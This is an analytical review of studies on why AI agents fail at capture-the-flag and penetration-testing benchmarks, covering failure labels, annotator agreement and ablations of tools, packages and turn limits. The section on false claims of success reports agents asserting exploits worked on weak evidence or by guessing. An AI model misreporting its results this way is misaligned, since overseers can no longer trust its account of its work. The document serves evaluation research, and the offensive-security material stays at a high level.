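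The designer of Mini RSA didn't expect anyone to factor the RSA modulus, N. The challenge's public description, which appears on the competition site CTFtime and in Cybersecurity Notes' *Mini RSA*, begins, "What happens if you have a small exponent?" RSA encrypts a message, written as a number M, by raising it to a power e (the exponent) and keeping only the remainder after division by N. If e is 7 and N is 3233, the message 3 becomes 3⁷ = 2187. This is smaller than N, so the division changes nothing, and anyone can recover the message by taking the seventh root. The description adds that the designer made M to the power e slightly larger than N. Taking the root of the encrypted message is therefore not enough, and the solver needs one further idea, but not the factors of N.

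InterCode-CTF takes its tasks from picoCTF, so the agent presumably had this hint in front of it. The task did not require factoring N, although Ji and colleagues credit the agent with correctly identifying the need to do so. The run failed mainly because the agent did not recognize the weakness that the description pointed to, though it knew a general fact about RSA.

Looking N up in an online database, as Ji and colleagues suggest, would have worked only if someone had already factored it, and people who solve the challenge as intended never learn the factors. Turtayev and colleagues' list of packages that the model had tried to use includes one for querying such a database, so agents don't always overlook this option.

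The lack of a tool could still partly explain the failure. Turtayev and colleagues also installed a program that tries known attacks on weak RSA keys. With such a program, an agent might get the flag without working out which weakness the key has. An evaluator could therefore attribute the same failed run to not recognizing the weakness or to not having the tool, depending on whether they consider choosing the attack part of the test.

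### Early counts of failures

In early 2024, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* also sorted the failed runs of three fully automatic agents by type. The paper gives only percentages, which correspond exactly to the counts below.

| Type of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up or returned no solution | 105 (47%) | 66 (37%) | 79 (34%) |
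| Wrong flag | 60 (27%) | 53 (29%) | 20 (9%) |
| Wrong use of the command line | 28 (13%) | 45 (25%) | 25 (11%) |
| Faulty code | 11 (5%) | 10 (6%) | 44 (19%) |
| File error | 13 (6%) | 1 (1%) | 20 (9%) |
| Connection error | 4 (2%) | 3 (2%) | 20 (9%) |
| Package missing or non-existent | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 25 (11%) |
| All failures | 223 | 180 | 233 |

Package errors account for about 1% of the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This category includes packages that the model invented, which no sandbox could have supplied. Practical errors of all kinds, from wrong commands to missing packages, account for 34% of GPT-4's failures, but three quarters of these errors were commands that the agent used incorrectly. Mixtral had many more package errors and much more faulty code than the two GPT models, and it lacked their built-in support for calling tools.

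The 1% figure is probably too low. Each run received a single label, so a run in which an installation failed and the agent then gave up may be counted in the first row. The sandbox also came with common security tools, and the agent had permission to install more. Missing packages would presumably cause more failures in a sandbox with fewer tools.

That matters for Ji and colleagues' remark about NYU CTF Bench, which comes from largely the same research group and uses a similar sandbox. Its prompt tells agents they may install system software and Python packages. Shao and colleagues sort the failed runs into five types: giving up, reaching the turn limit, failing to connect, exceeding the model's context length, and submitting a wrong answer. Connection failures, the only type that points to the environment, make up 4% of the failures for Claude 3, 7% for GPT-4 and 11% for GPT-3.5. None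 of the types covers missing packages, so the remark can't be checked against the published figures. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025), a later analysis that used a model to assign the causes, found that environment failures were among the rarest and gaps in knowledge the most common.

Failure labels also depend on the research set-up. In the NYU CTF Bench results, all of Mixtral's failures are labelled as wrong answers, compared with 9% in the group's earlier experiment. The challenges were different, but a change this large is probably due more to the software and the labels than to Mixtral.

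The strongest quantitative evidence for the practical explanation comes from tests of very small models. In *Auto-Pentester LLM Research*, a report from the security company NCC Group, Havard gave the open model Qwen3-8B a cryptography challenge and functions to list the challenges, read one, and run Python code. With five responses per trial, the model came up with the right solution in 98% of trials but captured the flag in only 24%.

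The most common reason for failure was that the model never made a valid call to run its code, often because it kept repeating its plan. The second most common was an error in the code, usually because the script tried to load a library that was not installed. The agent then tried to install the library, but the sandbox blocked the installation. The challenge can be solved without any library, and the script in the successful run that Havard reproduces uses only functions built into Python. These agents got stuck because they tried to install the missing package instead of writing a few lines of code themselves.

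A slightly larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, found the solution in 80% of trials and the flag in 16%. Even a model this small can sometimes debug its own code. In one successful run, the agent's first script crashed because it combined two byte strings in a way Python does not allow, and the agent fixed it with its last remaining response. The challenges were simple and the models were far below the state of the art, and Havard notes that the models may have seen solutions in training.

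Havard then placed Qwen3-8B in a more elaborate scaffold with four cooperating sub-agents. Only 6% of 50 trials got as far as reading the challenge, and none ran any code. In the most successful trial, the sub-agents worked out the correct method, but the one responsible for commands sent an explanation in English instead of a command. The machine tried to execute the text and returned "File not found". The summarising sub-agent wrongly concluded that a required file was missing. A person who reads only the error messages could easily make the same mistake.

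### How a run stops and why it failed

Ji and colleagues do provide counts for CTFAgent, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo with up to 30 turns and one attempt per challenge. Besides the connection functions, it had a better decompiler (a program that turns machine code back into readable code), hints on using tools, and a searchable collection of CTF knowledge. The counts describe how its failed runs ended:

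| How the run ended | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the turn limit | 23 | 79 |
| Gave up | 1 | 67 |
| Ran out of memory for text | 4 | 28 |
| Total listed | 28 | 174 |
| Challenges not solved | 27 | 182 |

The totals differ slightly from the number of unsolved challenges. A bigger problem is that how a run ended doesn't show why it failed. An agent that can't install a package may keep trying until it reaches the turn limit, give up, or fill its memory with error messages, and an agent that never understood the challenge may do the same.

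The way a run ends can be misleading about why it failed. In the original InterCode-CTF experiment, Yang and colleagues report that all 60 of GPT-4's failed runs used up their ten turns, but the turn limit probably doesn't explain the failures. The agent solved nothing from its fifth turn through its tenth, and if it had simply needed more time, it should have found some flags in those six turns. CTFAgent made better use of long runs and solved some challenges after more than 20 turns.

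Ji and colleagues read the logs of the runs in which CTFAgent reached its turn limit and offer two tentative explanations for why this happened so often. First, the interactive connection they added to improve the agent delivers output in small pieces, and each piece uses up a turn. Second, when its first approach failed, the agent sometimes identified another vulnerability but did not pursue it, and filled its remaining turns with irrelevant text, such as remarks on the significance of CTF competitions.

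## Studies that classify failed runs by cause

To measure how often missing packages and broken scripts stop agents, several research groups have read large samples of failed runs and recorded what went wrong in each. Problems with tools or the environment appear in 56% of failures in one study and account for about a quarter in two others, while other researchers consider them minor. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose tasks and defined causes.

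### How researchers label a run

Researchers classify failed runs by reading their trajectories, the full records of the model's reasoning, its commands and their outputs. In open coding, they start without a fixed list of causes, describe what went wrong in the runs, and group the descriptions into categories. Yu and colleagues used this method. Two of them read the same 60 failed runs, merged their notes into nine causes, and used these to classify all 291 failed runs in their study.

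The alternative is to write the list of causes first. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, a language model chose from 21 categories set by the researchers. This is much faster, but a failure that fits none of the categories still has to be put in one of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which deals with groups of models that debate a question, includes a check for this problem. Three annotators described each of 200 failed runs in their own words before they saw the list, and the researchers then measured how many of the descriptions the list covered.

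Studies also differ in whether annotators can give a run more than one label. Suppose an agent calls a program that the machine lacks, finds a substitute, and later forgets a password it had discovered. An annotator who can use several labels counts the run under both missing tools and memory, while one limited to a single label has to decide which problem mattered more. Yu and colleagues allowed several labels, and their percentages add up to 436%, an average of about 4.4 causes per failed run. Deng and colleagues sorted failures into categories whose percentages add up to 100%. A cause can therefore look much more common in Yu and colleagues' study even if it occurs equally often in both.

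These judgments are partly subjective, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. For wrong assumptions about the environment, the label closest to missing tools, Yu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 48 of the 60 runs (80%). The kappa of 0.57 implies that they would have agreed on about 32 by chance. They therefore agreed on about 16 more runs than expected by chance, out of a possible 28 or so.

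The annotators agreed on 97% of runs about whether an agent had nearly succeeded but failed to collect the final proof. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65 because the label is rare, and two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance.

A third expert joined the annotators to discuss disputed runs, and the three decided each label by majority vote. The final labels are therefore probably more reliable than you would expect from the kappa. But the annotators disagreed about the environment label in one run out of five, so another team could easily get a share several points higher or lower.

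People seem to agree more easily on what an agent achieved than on why it failed. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, human raters judged whether an agent had reached each checkpoint, such as recovering a password, with an average kappa of 0.78. When one language model summarised the log and another judged the summary, kappa against the human raters reached 0.72. When a different model wrote the summaries, every judge did worse than chance.

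### Errors that decide the outcome

Even when everyone agrees on a label, the problem it describes may not be why the run failed. In the InterCode-CTF log where GPT-4 called "python" on a machine that only had "python3", the agent made the kind of wrong assumption that Yu and colleagues count, but still captured the flag.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success, and counts the earliest decisive error as the cause. To test whether an error is decisive, researchers have to change that step and run the agent again from there. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, does this repeatedly, because a model may act differently each time, and measures how much the change affects the results. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports that small corrections to the responsible steps repaired 42.7% of failed runs, although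 its method allows a predicted outcome in place of a new run.

Language models are poor at finding decisive errors by reading alone. According to Shah, the best of them identify the responsible step only about 14% of the time on a standard set of failed runs. Human experts may do better, but none of the five security studies compared below tested its labels by changing single steps.

Labelling successful runs as well is a check that takes less work. If agents make a certain mistake just as often when they succeed, it probably explains few failures. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs on reverse-engineering challenges. In successful runs, agents moved on from analysing the program to building a script that works out the answer, while in failed runs they tended to go back and analyse the program again. The pattern held for all nine models. Yu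 and colleagues labelled only failures, so it is unknown how many of their successful runs also contained wrong assumptions about the environment.

### When the agent starts with the name of the vulnerability

Yu and colleagues set 20 tasks on servers with publicly known vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2023, mostly in web applications. The agent received access to the target, the vulnerability's number in the public CVE catalogue, and a goal such as reading a certain file. These tasks are not strictly CTF challenges, and they leave out most of the work of recognising a flaw. Three systems each attempted every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1. Of the 360 runs, 69 succeeded.

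PentestGPT proposes commands to a person, who enters them and returns the output, while PentestAgent and EnIGMA run their own commands. The table shows how many failed runs contained each problem. Its two middle columns combine figures that Yu and colleagues report separately for each system and model.

| Problem | Human-operated (101 failures) | Autonomous (190 failures) | All (291 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
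| Could not build a valid attack procedure | 62% | 91% | 80.8% |
| Repeated a failed action within the run | 65% | 67% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly assumed that a tool or resource was available | 28% | 72% | 56.4% |
| Drifted away from the attack | 50% | 59% | 56.0% |
| Took weak evidence for success | 21% | 65% | 49.8% |
| Tied the vulnerability to the wrong target | 51% | 38% | 42.6% |
| Misused a tool | 35% | 43% | 39.9% |
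| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run | 43% | 32% | 35.7% |
| Got close but did not obtain the final proof | 2% | 11% | 7.9% |

Wrong assumptions about the environment occurred in 27% to 29% of PentestGPT's failures, depending on the model, and in 61% to 80% of the autonomous systems' failures. Yu and colleagues attribute PentestGPT's lower rate to its human operator. This is plausible because an agent that runs its own commands has to know what its machine contains.

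The human-operated system succeeded in 16% of its runs, compared with 21% for the two autonomous systems. If these assumptions usually decided the outcome, it should have had a large advantage. The systems differ in many other ways, so this is not a clean experiment, but it suggests that many wrong assumptions delay an agent by a few steps rather than making the whole run fail.

The label is also broader than missing tools, since it covers any command, library, script or file path that the agent wrongly assumed was present. Some of these, such as a script that nobody ever wrote, would be missing from a well-equipped computer too. The 56.4% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of failures that missing tools can explain than to an estimate of it.

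The results better fit the other half of Ji and colleagues' explanation, that agents can't repair what they have written. In four out of five failures, the agent broadly understood the vulnerability at some point but couldn't turn that understanding into a working procedure. Typical problems were wrong parameters, missing steps, and no way to get the result back from the server. Two thirds of the failures contained a repeated mistake. One agent resubmitted an edit to a script after the software had rejected it with a warning not to retry it.

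We can't tell from the labels whether such agents lack knowledge or debugging skill, because an agent could avoid more faulty requests by knowing the attack better or fix more of them by making better use of error messages. When PentestAgent switched from GPT-4.1 to the stronger GPT-5.1, the share of its failures with repeated mistakes within a run fell from 76% to 39%, but the share without a valid procedure stayed around 90%.

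Yu and colleagues also stress that agents that drift away from the attack tend to repeat failed actions. Repetition occurred in 75% of failures with drift, but their totals imply a rate of 56% in failures without it, so the link is modest.

Agents often got stuck before they could launch the attack, even when they had the vulnerability's name. In 39% of failures, the main obstacle was confirming which part of the target was vulnerable. In 35% it was triggering the flaw, and in only 6% it was finding the target. One agent mistook the catalogue number for a flaw in a different program and spent its effort searching the server for that program.

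### False claims of success

The systems claimed success in 132 runs, but Yu and colleagues rejected 63 of these claims (48%) after reading the full records. To count as a success, a run had to produce the specific output the task asked for by exploiting the named vulnerability. In some rejected runs, the agent's only evidence was an unusual response from the server. One agent received an error message after its attack and continued as if the attack had worked.

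Other agents guessed their answer or reached it by a route unrelated to the vulnerability. A CTF competition would accept such an answer if it was correct, just as benchmarks counted the two runs in which agents got the flag from memory or from a published write-up. Some of the 63 claims are therefore invalid only under this study's stricter rules.

The label for taking weak evidence as success applies to 145 failed runs, more than twice the number of invalid claims, because it also covers misjudged intermediate steps. The share of failures with this label varied widely between systems. Changing the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 lowered the share from 32% to 7% for PentestGPT but raised it from 81% to 90% for EnIGMA.

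CTFs check flags automatically, so an agent cannot raise its score by falsely claiming success. An agent that treats a broken step as successful can still lower its score, because it is then unlikely to debug that step. The mistake also makes the log harder to interpret, since the log may end with a confident statement and no error message pointing to the fault.

### Short puzzles and long attacks

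Deng and colleagues sampled 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. The tasks ranged from XBOW web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, to a practice network of five computers, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines. The rest were 13 single practice machines. Two researchers labelled the runs independently and settled their differences by discussion, but they report no kappa score for their agreement.

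They attribute 42% of the failures to capability gaps, with 26% due to a missing tool or wrong syntax and 16% to misread output or a lack of knowledge. The other 58% are planning and memory problems. Agents forgot earlier findings (18%), committed too early to one line of attack (16%), struck the wrong balance between exploring and attacking (12%), or completed single steps without connecting them (12%).

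A run counts as a capability gap if the agent describes the right attack and then issues faulty commands. It counts as a planning problem if the agent has already used its tools successfully but then loses track of what to do next. Capability gaps are close to the failures that Ji and colleagues describe, but the 26% does not measure how often tools were missing, because an agent that gets a command's syntax wrong has the tool. The scheme has no category for an agent that never recognises the vulnerability, so annotators had to put such runs under lack of knowledge or one of the planning problems.

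The split changes with the length of the task. Capability gaps account for 68% of failures on XBOW, while planning and memory problems account for 79% on the five-computer network. This makes sense because an agent has little to remember in a one-step puzzle, but an attack across several machines may depend on a password it found much earlier.

The overall figure of 42% therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If the figure for single machines falls between the other two, fewer than half of the 200 runs must have come from XBOW. For a benchmark of short puzzles, 68% would be the better figure. Deng and colleagues say that better tooling resolves these failures, but when they gave one agent additional tool documentation, this resolved a much smaller share.

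### Recognition and the missing browser

Bouchari and colleagues found that recognition was the main bottleneck on 30 of the same XBOW challenges, accounting for seven of their most elaborate agent's 11 failures. XBOW has not published official solutions, so the researchers first solved all 30 by hand, which let them check whether an agent had the right idea.

The three cross-site scripting challenges, or 27% of the failures, are the clearest candidates for environment failures. An agent with only a command line and Python receives a web page as text, so the code it planted there never runs and it can't see whether its attack works.

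An agent may not need a browser, however. Deng and colleagues' own agent solved 91% of the full XBOW set, which includes cross-site scripting, and they attributed none of its remaining failures to the lack of a browser. The 38 security tools they list for the agent do not include an ordinary browser. Either some of these tools performed the functions of a browser, or an agent can solve at least some of the challenges without one.

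Bouchari and colleagues also attribute one failure to a technical obstacle. The challenge depends on sending several requests at the same moment, and their agents carry out one action at a time. But the agents could run Python, and a single Python script can send many requests at once. They more likely failed because they didn't realise that timing mattered, which is what the researchers report about Claude Code on the same challenge.

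The researchers' explanation for a third group of failures is hard to reconcile with their own count. The types of challenge they describe as failing contain 11 challenges, the same number that went unsolved. Four of these involve injection, in which an attacker slips commands or database queries into a website's input. The researchers say these attacks require long exchanges that fill up the model's memory. But the agent recognised the flaw in only four of the failed challenges, and three of those involved cross-site scripting, so at most one injection challenge can have failed after the agent recognised the flaw.

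### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

*Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?* (Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) tested two coding agents on 28 challenges. The challenges come from competitions held after the models' training data ends, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, found the flaw in 27 challenges and solved 11. Codex CLI, with GPT-5.3, found it in 26 and solved 16. So 26 of the 29 failures were execution failures, in which the agent had found the flaw but did not solve the challenge.

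For each failed run, two specialists with at least five years' experience identified the last stage the agent had completed. Most agents got stuck at the stage where an attacker makes the program reveal a memory address. An attacker usually needs this address before taking control of the program, because modern operating systems load a program at a different, random place in memory each time it starts. The agents completed this stage in only 6 of the 29 failed challenges.

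Fujiwara and colleagues describe two common patterns. In one, the agent skipped the stage and tried to take control of the program immediately, and the program crashed. In the other, the agent's first step silently damaged the program's memory, and when later steps failed for reasons the agent didn't understand, it retried the same approach. The second pattern is poor debugging, but the fault is much harder to find than a missing package because no error message identifies it.

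They also searched the logs for signs that the agents misjudged which tools they had. Claude Code invented the locations of scripts for a reverse-engineering program but never called a missing system command. Codex CLI did call missing commands, but it always wrote its own analysis scripts correctly. It also solved more challenges, so the missing commands can't have held it back much.

Failures in reverse engineering follow a third pattern. Benkraouda and colleagues gave nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families the same standard set of tools and 88 challenges from picoCTF and NYU CTF Bench. They divided the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. On hard challenges, agents could usually recover a program's structure but failed to understand what it did. The tools had already worked by that point, so missing software probably does not explain most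 of these failures.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* covers longer tasks, in which an agent must break into a complete virtual machine. It divides each of ten challenges into checkpoints taken from a published solution and gives credit for each one reached. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the others reached between 5% and 22%. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so these scores do not represent the best available.

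The study uses checkpoints to measure how far each agent got, but it doesn't count failures by cause. The researchers blame a lack of persistence and poor use of earlier results. Some agents repeated failing commands or started over several times. Others rarely saved what they had found, even though the machine kept its files throughout the run, and then had to redo the work. Basic tool use was not among the main obstacles, probably in part because the agents worked on the well-equipped Kali Linux.

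### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Tasks | Models | Does the agent start with the flaw's name? | Failures of recognition | Problems with tools or environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 20 known vulnerabilities | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | Yes | 43% chose the wrong target for the flaw | 56% wrong assumptions, 40% tool misuse (overlapping) |
| Deng and colleagues | Web puzzles, single machines, a network | GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two others | No | No separate label | 26% missing tool or wrong syntax |
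| Bouchari and colleagues | 30 web puzzles | GPT-5 | No | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 (no browser) |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | 28 binary challenges | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 | No | 3 of 29 | No count |
| *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* | 10 virtual machines | 10 lower-priced models | No | No count | No count, but not a main obstacle |

Telling the agent the vulnerability's name makes tool problems look more important. Take the imaginary agent from the beginning, which recognises the technique in 80% of runs and has the tools for it in 80% of those. Out of 1,000 runs, 597 fail, 160 of them (27%) for lack of a tool. If the evaluators tell the agent the technique, all 1,000 runs get as far as needing the tools, and 200 fail there. Total failures drop to 496, so missing tools now account for 40% of them, although the sandbox is the same. This probably explains some of the gap between Yu and colleagues'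 figures and the others.

The type of task matters at least as much. The agents that Fujiwara and colleagues tested found nearly every flaw, but they then had to get through several difficult stages. In a web puzzle that takes one to three steps, an agent has fewer chances to fail after it recognises the flaw. Some web flaws, such as those in business logic, are also hard to recognise. A benchmark with more binary challenges will therefore show more execution failures, even with the same agent and sandbox.

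Researchers can also classify the same event differently. If a command fails because the machine lacks a program, one annotator may blame the machine and another may blame the agent for not checking. Yu and colleagues' label, which applies to 56% of failures, refers to the agent's wrong assumption. The corresponding category in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, "Infrastructure or Environment Failure", was among the rarest. The studies also differ in their tasks and systems, but the labels alone could produce different results from logs with similar errors.

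In that study, two ways of analyzing the same data also suggest different causes of failure. Gaps in knowledge are its most frequent label, but the agents' scores for understanding the vulnerability differed little between successful and failed runs. The large differences were in carrying out the attack, working efficiently and adapting to setbacks. Part of this is true almost by definition, since a run without a flag rarely contains a complete attack, but the comparison still points to execution rather than knowledge.

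The mix of failures also changes as agents improve. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) tested agents outside security competitions, on tasks that required installing an analysis program and running it on a software project. Of 182 failed runs by four agents, 67 (37%) got stuck installing or building software. For one agent designed for this work, the share was 7%, and half of its failures came from misusing the analysis program after installing it. Percentages from one generation of agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the next will fail.

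Bouchari and colleagues count challenges that their agent never solved in three attempts, while Yu and colleagues and Deng and colleagues count individual failed runs. Counting runs gives more weight to bad luck and careless errors, because it includes failures on challenges that the agent can solve on another attempt. The choice makes little difference for Bouchari and colleagues' agent, which failed in 37 of its 90 runs, because 33 of those failures were on the 11 challenges that it never solved.

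## Experiments that give agents better tools and more time

In an ablation, researchers add or remove one component, run the agent on the same challenges again, and compare the scores. This measures the component's effect, which an annotator labeling failed runs can only guess at. If a log shows a missing package, for example, the annotator can't tell whether the agent would have captured the flag with it or failed at the next step. Comparing scores also resolves cases that can mislead an annotator, such as an error that the agent worked around, or a recognition failure that began with a file the agent couldn't open.

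An ablation's result applies only to the model, scaffold and challenges tested. Agents also act differently from run to run, so a difference of a few solved challenges may be due to chance. And researchers who change several things at once can't tell which change mattered.

### Taking away packages, time and turns

Turtayev and colleagues ran an early ablation of this kind on InterCode-CTF in 2024. Their best agent used GPT-4o to choose commands and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to write a plan during the run. With 30 turns and up to five attempts per task, it solved 81 of 85 tasks. They then changed one part at a time:

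| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | 2 |
| No added packages | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No plan | 78 | 3 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No "structured output" | 73 | 8 |
| The smaller GPT-4o-mini chooses commands | 71 | 10 |

The team had added 16 pieces of system software and ten Python packages because the model kept trying to use them. If missing packages caused most failures, removing these should have reduced the number of solved tasks by far more than three.

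How Yang and colleagues built the benchmark helps explain the small loss. They solved every task themselves on the original machine before including it, and added software where a task needed it, so a person could solve all the tasks without the later additions. The packages GPT-4o kept trying to load were probably convenient or familiar, but few were essential.

Turtayev and colleagues don't state whether the agent could install packages during the ablation, but it probably could. The agent fetched data from a website in one of their runs, so the sandbox evidently had an internet connection, and an installation command in one of the original logs ran without a permission error. With 30 turns, the agent also had time for repairs. The experiment therefore compares packages installed in advance with packages that the agent may have to fetch, and the loss could be larger on a machine without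 internet access. But the result is also evidence against failed installations being a major cause of failure, because an agent that often got stuck installing what it needed should have lost more than three tasks.

Allowing five attempts can hide a loss of reliability. An agent that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.5^5$). If a missing package lowered its chance per attempt from 50% to 35%, its chance over five attempts would fall only to 88% ($1 - 0.65^5$). If the agent needed a package and could not install it, all five attempts would fail, so the score would still reflect the problem.

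The scores have no error bars, and a loss of three tasks could be due to chance. Suppose the agent without the packages lost three tasks and gained none, and that each of the three was equally likely to change in either direction. All three would then change in the same direction a quarter of the time ($2 \times 0.5^3$). The same calculation for the eight tasks lost without structured output gives less than 1%. The researchers also used their best configuration as the starting point, and the highest of several scores is usually raised a little by chance, so the same agent might have solved fewer than 81 tasks on a second try.

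Structured output, an OpenAI feature that forces the model's reply into a fixed format, had the largest effect apart from the switch to a weaker model. The format lets the scaffold identify exactly where a command begins and ends. Turtayev and colleagues report that it helped the agent write valid commands, run Python reliably and submit flags correctly. When they removed it, they went back to InterCode's original method of extracting commands from the model's text. In one of the original logs, InterCode's software apparently ran only the first half of each command. The result supports Ji and colleagues' complaint about unfriendly environments much better than their complaint about missing packages.

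Neither limit made much difference. With each command limited to 10 seconds, the agent solved three fewer tasks. Few of these high-school puzzles therefore depend on slow computation. With 10 turns the agent still solved 77 tasks, while GPT-4o in the original set-up, also with 10 turns, had solved only 43 in ten attempts, so most of the gain came from something other than longer runs. Turtayev and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a prompt that makes the model write down its reasoning before each command, but they did not test the final agent without that prompt.

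The effects in the table may also depend on each other. An agent with 30 turns has time to install a missing package, but an agent with 10 might run out of turns. Removing both the packages and the extra turns could therefore reduce the number of solved tasks by more than seven, the sum of the two rows.

Even on the unimproved machine, GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with ten attempts, up from 26 with one. Every attempt started on the same machine, so for the 17 additional tasks, the agent either already had what it needed or could get it.

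Turtayev and colleagues dropped the 12 tasks that depend on vanished internet resources, so their experiment excludes the most obvious environment failures. If they had kept those tasks, their best agent would have solved 81 of 97, and the environment would have caused 12 of its 16 failures. Evaluators differ on which tasks to exclude. A later version of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, written for the Inspect software, leaves out 22 tasks because they need internet access.

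### An agent built around the diagnosis

Ji and colleagues designed CTFAgent to correct the weaknesses they had seen in knowledge tests and logs. One of its two modules, the knowledge module, searches a collection of techniques drawn from published write-ups. It gives the agent the closest matches once when the agent reads a challenge's code and again whenever the agent proposes an attack.

The environment module combines live connections to servers, hints on using tools, and a better decompiler. Some of the hints are closer to advice on strategy. For example, if the agent asks for a program's low-level code, it receives a hint to look at the more readable decompiled version before analysing anything. A higher score with the module therefore can't be attributed to better tools alone, and the researchers did not test the three parts separately.

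They ran GPT-4-Turbo once on each of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks, with the full system and with each module removed. They also recorded how often the agent identified the right vulnerability. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| | Identified | Solved | Failed before identifying | Failed after identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode baseline | 48 | 39 | 52 | 9 |
| Full CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 18 | 9 |
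| Without environment module | 69 | 61 | 31 | 8 |
| Without knowledge module | 76 | 59 | 24 | 17 |

The environment module seems to have helped almost entirely by letting the agent recognise more vulnerabilities. Ji and colleagues conclude instead that it helps mainly when the agent exploits a vulnerability it has found, but in their counts, the agent without the module identified 13 fewer vulnerabilities and solved 12 fewer tasks. Once it had identified a vulnerability, it solved the task 88% of the time without the module and 89% of the time with it. The baseline failed 61 tasks, 52 of them because it did not recognise the vulnerability, so a module that helped only after recognition could have added at most nine tasks.

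This supports the practical explanation, though not in the way its proponents expected. With poor tools or awkward access to a server, an agent may never see enough of a challenge to find the weakness. Counts of failures by cause will usually include such runs under recognition and so understate the role of the environment. The clearest case is binary exploitation, where the agent identified all four vulnerabilities with the module and none without it. In reverse engineering, where a better decompiler should help most, the module made little difference (21 to 20).

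By contrast, without the knowledge module, the agent identified 6 fewer vulnerabilities, but its failures after identification rose from 9 to 17. Many agents that identify a weakness evidently don't know how to attack it. In cryptography, where missing packages should matter most, the agent solved 11 tasks with the full system, 10 without the environment module, and 6 without the knowledge module.

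Ji and colleagues' first example of what goes wrong is missing Python packages, but none of the improvements they describe in the environment module supplies these packages. The experiment therefore tests their general claim about unfriendly environments, but not their claim about failed installations and missing packages like gmpy2.

The comparison with the baseline is less informative than the comparisons between versions of CTFAgent. Some of the rise from 39 to 73 may come from CTFAgent's 30 turns and different software rather than its modules, and the researchers did not test a version with neither module. The collection of techniques may also have included write-ups of the test challenges, which would exaggerate the value of the knowledge module.

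Ji and colleagues gave a better model, o1-preview, the 27 tasks that CTFAgent had failed with GPT-4-Turbo, and it solved 11 of them without additional tools. They had to change the prompts because o1-preview could not call tools in the same way, but the environment was otherwise the same.

On the harder NYU CTF Bench, the environment module mattered more than the knowledge module. The full system solved 18 of 200 challenges (9%), compared with 13 without the knowledge module and 8 without the environment module. The benchmark's own agent had also solved 8, so the knowledge module brought no improvement without better tools. The decompiler may have helped, since the agent solved 6 reverse-engineering challenges with the environment module and 3 without it.

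Ji and colleagues also entered CTFAgent in a live competition, picoCTF 2024, where it solved 19 of 46 challenges and the NYU agent solved 12. In the web category, each solved three of seven. They attribute CTFAgent's weakness in that category to graphical security tools that it could not operate. CTFAgent was designed to fix the environment, but it still lacked some of the tools people use.

Interactive tools had a smaller effect in EnIGMA, another agent tested on NYU CTF Bench. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, they improved its results by 2.1%, while including worked solutions to similar challenges in the prompt improved them by 6.2%.

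### Tool documentation and a prediction of 77%

Deng and colleagues tested their diagnosis by giving PentestGPT documentation and usage instructions for security tools. Its score on the 104 XBOW challenges rose from 27% to 38%. They regard this as confirmation that engineering can fix what they call capability gaps, such as missing tools and wrong syntax.

The direction of the change fits their diagnosis, but the size does not. Deng and colleagues also state that 68% of failures on XBOW "resolve with improved tooling". PentestGPT failed 73% of the challenges, so fixing 68% of those failures should have brought its score to

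$$27 + 0.68 \times 73 \approx 77\%$$

The documentation delivered 11 of the predicted 50 points. Put differently, it fixed about 15% of the failures.

Part of the shortfall arises because documentation is only one kind of tooling, and it doesn't help an agent that lacks the program it describes. In the researchers' example of a capability gap, an agent recognises a flaw in a website's database queries but lacks either the program that exploits it or the right instructions for that program.

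The 68% also comes from a sample of runs by five systems, so the figure for PentestGPT alone could be lower. It is based on labels that the researchers assigned by reading logs, before they changed anything. An agent that gets past a malformed command can still fail at a later step. The published results don't show how much of the gap is due to incomplete tooling and how much to later failures.

A newer model helped more than the documentation. PentestGPT scored 42% on XBOW with GPT-5, 15 points more than with GPT-4o. The gap between the best and worst of the five systems also narrowed, from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues infer that many design features, including automatic retrieval of tool documentation, mostly made up for weaknesses of older models.

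Longer instructions do not always help either. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes an agent called STRIATUM-CTF, whose software checks each command against a list of valid ones before running it. The agent did about equally well with 55 lines of instructions and with 4,147. The test had only 15 problems, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, this result and the effect of structured output in the InterCode-CTF ablation suggest that well-formed commands matter more than long instructions.

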